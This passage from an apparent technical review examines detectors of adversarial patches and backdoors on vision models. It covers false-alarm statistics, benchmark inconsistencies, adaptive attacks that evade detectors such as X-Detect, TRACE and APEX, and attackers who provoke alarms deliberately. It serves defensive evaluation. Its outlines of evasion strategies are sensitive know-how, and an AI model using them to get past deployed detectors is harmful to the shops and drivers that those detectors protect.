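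Catching a larger share of attacks barely helps when they are this rare. Catching all of them would raise the true alerts from 0.75 to 1, but there would still be 200 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0075%. To support a rate that low, a test would need about 40,000 independent benign visits with no false alarms, which would take 40 days in a shop with 1,000 customers a day.

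The number of visits with a false alert depends on whether the reported rate is per visit or per product. If the 2% is per product and every customer buys 20 products, about 3,300 of the 10,000 visits lead to at least one false alert.

Video multiplies the number of checks again. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 1,080 alerts an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Even if the system merges runs of ten suspicious frames into one alert, an operator still gets 108 an hour. Limiting false alarms to one frame an hour would require a rate below 0.001%.

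Measuring false alerts per hour directly is more useful. If a camera runs for H hours without one, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alert rate is about 3 ÷ H per hour, assuming alerts occur independently and at a steady rate. A hundred hours without a false alert would support a claim of no more than one every 33 hours. Those hours would need to include nights, weekends and different weather, because footage of an empty car park would be very weak evidence.

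### Which benign scenes look like attacks

A detector can have a low average false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs but a high rate on a particular kind of scene. Wang and colleagues tested their defence, APEX, for this by adding patches to PeopleArt, a set of 1,529 abstract paintings of people. APEX still found 78.4% of the patches, but its false-positive rate was 27.52%, compared with 5.6% for conspicuous patches on photographs. It did well on divisionist paintings, which consist of separate dabs of colour, but made more mistakes on mechanistic cubism, especially around faces.

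Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The paintings' irregular strokes and patterns resemble those of patches, and object detectors trained on photographs often fail to find painted people, so APEX searches the wrong parts of the picture. As in the tests on photographs, every image contained a patch, so the 27.52% does not measure how often untouched paintings would trigger an alert. Posters, murals and printed shirts can have similar shapes and are more likely than abstract paintings to appear in security footage, so the test would be worth repeating on images of them without patches.

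In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, PAD tended to mistake people for patches. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in their physical tests, where PAD covered parts of people's bodies. With YOLOv4 and a printed patch one metre away, 27.6% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 15.4% with PAD and 3.6% with Jedi. Wang and colleagues attribute PAD's weaker result to its covering of people's bodies. An error on a harmless region was thus counted as a successful attack, and a reader looking only at benign results would miss it.

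According to Zheng and colleagues, NutNet and LGS also tend to mistake parts of the background for patches, which fits their losses of clean AP. Comparing two averages in the benchmark of the IoU between the marked pixels and the real patch can reveal this error. One average weights every image equally, and the other pools the pixels from all images before calculating the IoU.

Suppose a defence marks 900 of a patch's 1,000 pixels in each of two images, but in the second it also marks 9,000 pixels of background. The IoUs are 0.90 and 0.09, so the average per image is 0.50. The pooled figure is 1,800 ÷ 11,000, or 0.16. A pooled figure well below the average per image suggests that the defence wrongly marks large areas of background. This comparison isn't reliable, though, because NutNet passes it despite its known tendency to mark backgrounds. It also can't replace a test on benign images,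 because the IoU on an image with no patch is zero whether the defence wrongly marks ten pixels or ten thousand.

Feng and colleagues looked at why their two probes raised false alarms on benign images. The canary, which should disappear only near a patch, sometimes also disappears against a complex background. The woodpecker, which is meant to restore hidden objects, can strengthen a vague shape until the target model detects it as a person. The canary could well cause more false alarms for a camera in a cluttered shop, and the woodpecker for one overlooking a cloakroom.

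Tests under difficult conditions often report only how well a defence handles attacks. Wang and colleagues attached patches to pedestrians and other objects in street scenes with sun, rain, fog and darkness. APEX found 71.9% of the patches on average, PAD 62.2%, Jedi 43.9% and SAC 39.2%. They also tested APEX in four places, from a hallway at 200 lux to the open air at 10,000 lux, and at most 4.0% of attacks succeeded in any of them. Neither result measures how often APEX would mark a wet road or a pair of headlights in a scene with no patch.

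Kumar and Agarwal made 4,800 noisy versions of clean photographs, which could be used to measure false alarms. But their overview of the dataset lists these images under "attack". Camera noise is common in dim light, so a false-alarm test has to count an alert on such an image as an error.

Harmless stickers are a particularly informative test because they show whether a defense flags attacks or anything stuck on an object. A shop could test with its own discount labels. REAP, a benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, could supply a similar test for road signs. It contains 14,651 annotated real signs in 8,433 street photographs, and its software places any digital patch on a sign with the right angle and lighting. A tester could place an adversarial patch and then a harmless sticker of the same size on the same spot, so that only the pattern differs.

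REAP is less suitable for testing unfamiliar objects. Most of the original sign classes had fewer than ten examples, so Hingun and colleagues kept the 100 most common classes and ignored the rest when scoring. This makes sense for measuring attacks, but rare signs are where an attack detector might raise false alarms.

### Why the results for SAC disagree

SAC, which erases the patches it finds, has three very different records on benign scenes:

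| Test | Benign scenes | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | videos of products in a cart | alerts per video | 32–42% |
| Feng and colleagues | 6,071 photographs | alerts per image | 0.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | photographs of people | loss of clean AP50 | 0.00 points |

The choice of measure explains only part of the difference. Clean AP for people doesn't fall when SAC erases a piece of wall, whereas in the cart, any erasure that changes a product's label triggers an alert. SAC must also have marked almost nothing in Zheng and colleagues' photographs, because it left the AP of all 11 target models unchanged to two decimal places, and even a mask over part of one person would probably have changed some of those figures.

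SAC marked a great deal in the cart. Its masks don't depend on the target model, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% in the white-box test to 42% when the target models had other designs. If the benign videos were the same, SAC covered part of the scene in at least 42% of them, and some target models changed their labels more easily than others.

SAC's alerts were also nearly useless in the gray-box test, because it flagged benign videos about as often as attacked ones. Something about the cart scenes seems to have triggered it whether or not there was a patch. Product packaging is a plausible cause, since it often has bold printed rectangles and SAC completes its masks by looking for squares.

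Using video may have raised the false-alarm rate. If one changed frame is enough for an alert, a low rate per image becomes a high rate per video. At the 0.4% that Feng and colleagues measured, 100 independent frames would produce at least one false alarm 33% of the time, which is close to the lowest rate in the cart. Real frames are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still be large.

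The versions of SAC also differed. Zheng and colleagues used the original trained weights. Feng and colleagues retrained SAC on two kinds of patch that hide people from detectors. Hofman and colleagues implemented SAC from the description in its paper.

Feng and colleagues' version raised few false alarms partly because it recognised few kinds of attack. Its F1 scores imply that it caught about 71% of attacks of the kinds in its training data but only about 2% of other attacks. It caught none of the printed patches against YOLOv2. When Wang and colleagues tested SAC on printed patches, it did not change the attack success rate for any of the five target models at either distance.

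The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of unfamiliar packaging, one verdict per video and a differently trained network. The published figures can't show how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to run one version of SAC on both the cart videos and the photographs, then count the masks and changed labels and measure the lost AP on each set. Until then, neither 0.4% nor 42% is a safe estimate for a new site.

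DetectorGuard's reported false-alarm rates also differ. Xiang and Mittal measured rates between 0.9% and 4.0%, while Feng and colleagues report 15.5%. The 15.5% figure looks too low for Feng and colleagues' own data. They report 17.5% for one group of 3,405 benign images and 37.3% for a second group of 2,855, with only 189 images in both groups. If each image received one verdict, the overall rate must have been at least 24%. By the same calculation, ObjectSeeker's rate must have been at least 31%, rather than the reported 28.2%.

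The choice of benign images may explain part of DetectorGuard's gap. Feng and colleagues used the unaltered versions of images in which an attack had succeeded. Each contains an object that a patch can hide, and such objects may be harder for the target model to detect even without a patch. An ordinary camera also records empty corridors and other easy scenes.

### A test on 100,000 normal images

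Wan and Yang tested VoteAlign, which they published in November 2026, on enough benign images to measure a very low false-alarm rate. They chose the threshold using 50,000 benign images and then checked 100,000 others. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.0372%. TTP, which had the best detection rate of the rival methods in the main test, raised 89.

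TTP raises three times as many false alarms as VoteAlign, but a smaller test might not have shown this difference. With 1,000 images, VoteAlign would have had a 76% chance of raising no false alarms and TTP a 41% chance, so both could easily have been reported with a rate of zero.

VoteAlign's false-alarm rate does not carry over to a camera with an object detector. VoteAlign guards CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions. It reads features from several of CLIP's internal layers, which a defender with only query access cannot see. The attacks were faint changes across the whole image rather than patches, and they altered each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255. Wan and Yang trained VoteAlign on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images.

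In Wan and Yang's tests, even switching VoteAlign to another version of CLIP and retraining it reduced false alarms on the same images from 27 to 10. They had also used these test images in earlier reports, so the earlier results may have influenced the design. A new set of images would give a more reliable estimate.

The satellite images on which GeoLID needed recalibration were one of three unfamiliar kinds that Wan and Yang tested, with 2,000 benign examples of each. The table gives the false-alarm rates before recalibration, for a target of 0.5%:

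| Method | Food | Surface textures | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| TTP | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| GeoLID | 2.0% | 0.9% | 57.0% |
| ResidualDiag | 4.0% | 6.6% | 34.9% |

VoteAlign's two false-alarm rates of zero each have an upper limit of 0.15%, four times the limit from the main test. Its five false alarms on textures would be a reason to look more closely at patterned surfaces. GeoLID and ResidualDiag both had false-alarm rates below 0.1% on everyday photographs in the main test, where the target was stricter, so their failure on satellite images could not have been predicted from that result.

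Even a false-alarm rate of 0.027% would be too high for some uses. If it applied to each frame of a video at 30 frames a second, it would cause about 29 false alerts an hour.

### What a sound benign test would report

At a minimum, papers should report counts as well as percentages. A buyer learns much more from "No false alarms in 1,700 videos of 20 products, recorded in one cart" than from "0% FPR". The counts should include the number of different products, places and days, and the confidence limit should allow for repeated recordings of the same ones. False alarms should be reported per unit that matters to the people affected, such as a shop visit or an hour of video.

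Testers need two separate sets of benign scenes. One should be an ordinary sample of what the camera records, including quiet periods, because only such a sample can predict the number of alerts per day. The other should concentrate on likely causes of error, such as discount stickers, posters, patterned clothes, new products, glare and poor light. Averaging the two rates would give a figure that doesn't apply to any real setting. Each difficult category needs its own count, with about 300 independent scenes and no false alarms to put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 1%.

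Scenes that the target model gets wrong belong in the test as well, with a separate count of the alerts they cause.

The settings have to stay fixed throughout, and the report should name the target model, the version of the attack detector and the data used to train it. It should also give the detection rate at the threshold used for the false-alarm rate, so that readers don't mistake an attack detector that never raises an alarm for a precise one. If the defence alters the image before it reaches the target model, the report must also include the average precision on clean images for every relevant class.

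For the shopping cart, such a test might cover 30,000 visits in three shops. If it produced 12 false alerts, the rate would be 0.04% per visit, with an upper limit of 0.065% assuming the visits were independent. If nine of the 12 involved the same bottle of wine, that limit would be too low, but the shops would know which product's false alerts to fix. With one attack per 10,000 visits, the test would also include about three real attacks, so someone would have to review every alert before counting it as false.

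## Attackers who know about the attack detector

When attackers learn how the attack detector works, its detection rate can fall sharply, but its false-alarm rate stays the same because benign scenes don't change. A shop can therefore use a careful test on benign scenes to predict how often honest customers will face a false alert, but not how many thieves it will catch once they know how the detector works.

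An attacker who doesn't know about the attack detector tries only to fool the target model, while an adaptive attacker also tries to keep the scene's score below the alert threshold. If the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of benign scenes score below it, and any attack that scores in the same range goes undetected.

ADAV, the defence for vehicles, shows how much room this can leave an attacker. With its threshold at 39.9, for a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch 93% of ordinary patches. If an attacker found a patch that scored 33 on average, still well above the 25.5 of clean frames, and the spread of scores stayed the same, the detection rate would drop to 7% at the same threshold. Catching 93% of the new patches would require lowering the threshold to 26.1, which would flag 46% of clean frames.

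An attacker can evade the attack detector only if there is a pattern that the detector classifies as benign and that still fools the target model. Researchers use adaptive attacks to search for such patterns, but a weak attack may miss them.

### X-Detect and the attacks that did not converge

Hofman and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the target model's weights and X-Detect's settings. They extended a standard patch attack in three ways. The first targeted object extraction by favouring patches that share key points with the stored pictures of a cheap product. The second targeted scene processing by training the patch on altered copies of the scene. The third combined the two.

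With X-Detect's actual settings, none of the attacks produced a patch that both fooled the target model and evaded X-Detect. Hofman and colleagues then relaxed the settings and obtained patches that at least fooled the target model. The table compares the detection rates for these patches and the ordinary white-box patches.

| Patch designed to evade | Fooled the target model | Object extraction | Scene processing | Summed ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
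|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary white-box) | 80% | 98% | 89% | 92% | 88% |
| Object extraction | 99% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Scene processing | 89% | 100% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Both | 53% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Hofman and colleagues give X-Detect's minimum detection rate as 92% in their text, but the lowest value in their table is 90%. They conclude from these results that evading X-Detect is "not possible".

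The same results give reason to doubt that conclusion. X-Detect caught the patches designed to evade it at least as often as the ordinary ones, and usually more often. Of 100 ordinary attempts, 80 fool the target model and the two-stage ensemble misses 12% of those, so about ten succeed. Of 100 attempts with the combined adaptive attack, about five succeed. An attacker who knows about X-Detect can still use an ordinary patch, so this knowledge should never lower the attacker's success rate. The adaptive attack probably did worse because of a problem with the attack itself.

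One possible reason is that object extraction counts matching key points, and this count changes in whole steps, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it the same. An attack that improves a patch through tiny adjustments therefore gets no signal about which ones would help, even if a suitable patch exists. The relaxed settings may also have weakened the attack. The false-alarm rates in the adaptive test are identical to those in the ordinary one, which suggests that the patches were made against a simpler version of X-Detect than the full one that checked the videos.

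Research on image classifiers has a long record of such failures. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) warns that a defence that stops one imperfect attack may not stop others, and that an attack may fail for superficial reasons that a small change would fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes poor settings, such as too few rounds of optimisation, among these reasons. Attacks also commonly fail because the defence hides the gradients they follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that defences relying on this effect appear to defeat optimisation-based attacks, but that other attacks can get around them.

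A defence can pass tests against adaptive attacks and still be vulnerable, because the testers may not have found the right attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, so they concluded that each defence needs an attack tailored to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-evaluates another classifier defence, finds very little robustness, and adds that adaptive tests can themselves contain bugs.

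The X-Detect results therefore show only that three direct extensions of one patch attack did not evade it. This is useful to a shop, since a thief would need more skill than it takes to download and run existing software. But "not possible" cannot be literally true without a limit on the patch. If a thief wrapped the whole bottle in a picture of a milk carton, both branches would probably return "milk".

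### TRACE and the price of evasion

The attacker in TRACE's adaptive test has more power because they train the backdoored model. This is a realistic threat for a company that gets its object detector from an outside supplier, the situation TRACE is meant for. Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as scenes with a trigger differ more from clean scenes on TRACE's background and foreground measures.

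They tried four weights for the penalty, the highest 50 times the lowest. Each cell gives TRACE's F1 score, followed by the share of attacks that worked:

| Weight on evasion | Appearing attack | Hiding attack | Altering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.937 / 97.5% | 0.840 / 89.3% | 0.938 / 94.7% |
| Low | 0.916 / 94.4% | 0.820 / 84.1% | 0.867 / 93.3% |
| High | 0.766 / 84.3% | 0.608 / 75.2% | 0.748 / 81.0% |
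| Highest | 0.581 / 73.3% | 0.606 / 58.3% | 0.617 / 68.1% |

The attacker must give up some success to evade TRACE. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tradeoff during ordinary backdoor training. As the model learned to respond more reliably to the trigger, scenes with the trigger differed more from clean ones on TRACE's measures. They conclude that the adaptive attack fails and that TRACE is robust.

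Their figures support the trade-off but not this conclusion. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked scenes, an attack detector that flagged every scene would have an F1 score of 0.667. TRACE scores below that for all three attacks at the highest weight, and for the hiding attack at the second-highest weight, while more than half the attacks still work.

The attacker wants attacks that both work and go unnoticed. For the appearing attack, TRACE's AUROC fell from 0.942 at the lowest weight to 0.620 at the highest. If the scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, and the threshold gave a 5% false-alarm rate, TRACE's detection rate would fall from about 72% to 11%. If TRACE also caught working and failed attacks equally often, the share of all attempts that work unnoticed would rise from 27% to 65%. For the hiding attack, that share would rise from 51% to 69% at the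 second-highest weight, then drop to 53% at the highest, where too many attacks fail. An attacker would therefore do well to choose a moderate weight, and a defender should report results for the weight that suits the attacker best.

### Evading defences that erase patches

In their benchmark of patch defences, Zheng and colleagues assumed that attackers know each defence's design and parameters. They repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five defences, including SAC and NutNet, and designed new ones for the others. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was more resistant.

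Zheng and colleagues give different explanations for the defences that were harder to evade:

- PAD relies on the segmentation model SAM and on differences in content, which makes it hard to optimise a patch against it.
- DIFFender depends on a random process, so an attacker's adjustments don't have a consistent effect.
- Jedi and Zmask look for properties that patches need in order to work, namely dense, irregular detail in the image and unusually strong activations in the target model. A patch without these properties is less likely to be caught but also less able to fool the model.

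The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is the most convincing, because it gives a reason why even a better attack would struggle. The benchmark's ordinary attacks give some support for such a trade-off. GNAP's natural-looking patches, which SAC hardly marks, leave the AP50 for people at 73.5. Conspicuous patches from the AdvPatch attack lower it to 33.9 without a defence and 52.4 with SAC, so they do more harm even after SAC has erased some of them.

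The explanations for PAD and DIFFender are less reassuring, because both depend on the attack being hard to run. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through SAM, so they attacked PAD only indirectly, by making the patch more consistent with its surroundings. Their test does not show how PAD would fare against a direct attack. DIFFender's randomness causes a similar difficulty, since an attacker can learn little from one run about how the defence will behave on the next.

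PAD's image-dependent cut-off may explain both part of its robustness and its false alarms. A patch cannot evade PAD just by scoring below a known number, because something else in the scene has to score higher. But the cut-off also makes PAD mark the most suspicious parts of a benign scene, which may be why it sometimes covers people. Choosing between PAD and SAC on the benchmark's clean AP alone would have favoured SAC, which was easier to evade.

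Wang and colleagues tested APEX themselves, against attackers with full access to the target model and to the defence's code and data. The first attack suppressed the boxes that APEX uses to decide where to search. The second made the patch's colours resemble those around it, to reduce its signal on the blur map. After 500 rounds of training, the target model's AP with APEX was slightly lower than it was against the ordinary patch. They call this partial robustness and explain that these constraints weaken a patch's statistical traces but can't remove them.

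The attacks were a weak test of APEX's maps, however. The second attack matched only the average and spread of the colours, whereas the blur map uses mutual information, which depends on how pixel values occur together. A patch can have exactly the same colour average and spread as its surroundings and still stand out in mutual information. The paper's main text also describes an attack on the edge map, but according to the formulas in its appendix, the third attack only combined the first two. The edge map, which prevents many of APEX's false positives, may therefore not have been tested.

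APEX also depends on the assumption that a hiding attack can't push an object's confidence below about 0.1. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' query-only attack on YOLOv5 pushed it that low on most images. Other low-scoring boxes may still have covered the same objects, but the assumption needs a direct test.

Adaptive patches take longer to train, which Wang and colleagues mention as a further obstacle for attackers. A round of training took 18 seconds for the ordinary patch and between 25 and 50 seconds for the adaptive ones. Over 500 rounds, the total rises from 2.5 hours to at most 7 hours, which would hardly deter an attacker who can reuse the finished patch.

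A certificate like DetectorGuard's avoids the problem of judging attacks, but only for hiding attacks on the minority of objects it covers.

### What a robust attack detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a theorem that can be used to judge claims of robustness without running an attack. The theorem applies to systems that either label an image or reject it, where a rejection corresponds to an alert. It needs a measure of distance between images, such as the largest change to any colour value. A system is robust at distance ε for a benign image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system can't become robust by raising false alarms on everything.

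From such a system, one can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the system on the image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

To see why this works, take an attacked image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but then:

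d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system must therefore label x′ correctly too. The first step in this line uses the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly.

This classifier is impractical because searching all nearby images would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On that view, we should be as sceptical of a claim to detect attacks at distance ε as of a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2.

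The comparison takes false alarms into account. From published rates, Tramèr bounds a system's total error under attack:

error under attack ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate

One attack detector for small photographs had error rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44%, so its accuracy under attack would be at least 56% at the distance tested. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at half that distance, where the best one known at the time reached 10%. Tramèr examined 14 published defences and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Either their designers had made an unrecognised breakthrough, or the claims were wrong. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a number of the defences.

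Results for defences with mathematical guarantees are much more consistent with the theorem. On the same kind of photographs, one certified attack detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for colour changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, and the best certified classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4 levels.

The theorem does not transfer directly to patches because its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Patches are usually measured by the area they cover, and this measure doesn't obey that inequality. Suppose one patch on the left of a photograph turns image A into image B, and another patch on the right turns B into C. Both patches are small, but no single small patch turns A into C. An attack detector that withstands one patch may therefore fail on C.

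The argument does work for the stronger claim that an attack detector withstands any two patches of a given size. The smallest number of such patches needed to turn one image into another is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so if such a detector existed, so would a classifier that withstands any one such patch.

The theorem assumes one correct label per image, whereas an object detector returns a list of boxes that shift slightly even between similar benign scenes. To apply the theorem to object detection, someone would first have to define which lists count as correct. It applies more readily to attack detectors for image classifiers, such as VoteAlign. The theorem is a reason for caution about the results for X-Detect and PAD, but it doesn't make them implausible.

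### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker may also try to set off the attack detector. If it raises enough false alerts, staff may start to ignore it or switch it off, and a real adversarial patch can then go undetected.

The closest experimental evidence comes from attacks on certifiers, programs that check whether a given kind of manipulation could have changed a model's prediction. When a certifier can't rule this out, the system needs a fallback, such as a human decision. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz and Kwiatkowska, 2021) shows that an attacker who interferes with training can trigger this fallback at will. This moves most of the work to the fallback, which may become overloaded. The attacks worked on several datasets, model designs and certifiers, but did not involve object detectors or printed patches.

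The threat of attackers deliberately provoking alarms is plausible but still theoretical for attack detectors that guard object detectors. Provoking an alarm should often be easier than evading one, because the pattern doesn't have to fool the target model. A copy of a well-known patch might be enough to trigger a defence that relies only on appearance, such as SAC, even if the patch no longer fools the target model. X-Detect would be harder to provoke this way, since it raises an alert only when its classification differs from the target model's label.

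In the shop whose staff spend 40 minutes a day on 20 false alerts, suppose someone sticks a pattern that sets off the attack detector on a product that 300 customers buy that day. Staff then have to handle 320 alerts, which takes almost 11 hours. A threshold calibrated on benign scenes doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee doesn't cover scenes an attacker has prepared. If staff mark the alerts as harmless and the shop recalibrates with those scenes, the threshold rises and real attacks become easier.

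Alarms provoked by an attacker would be more dangerous if the system responded to them automatically. For example, a pattern that triggers DetectorGuard would leave a car with no detections from the affected camera. If a defence erases suspicious regions, an attacker could try to make it erase a road sign or a pedestrian.

A shop can limit the disruption from deliberate false alarms by grouping alerts by product and place, since 300 alerts about one product probably have one cause that staff can remove. There is no time for this in a moving car, so its designers need to know in advance how easily a pattern can set off the alarm. They could test this by optimising patterns to raise the attack detector's score on otherwise benign scenes and reporting how often these patterns cause an alert.
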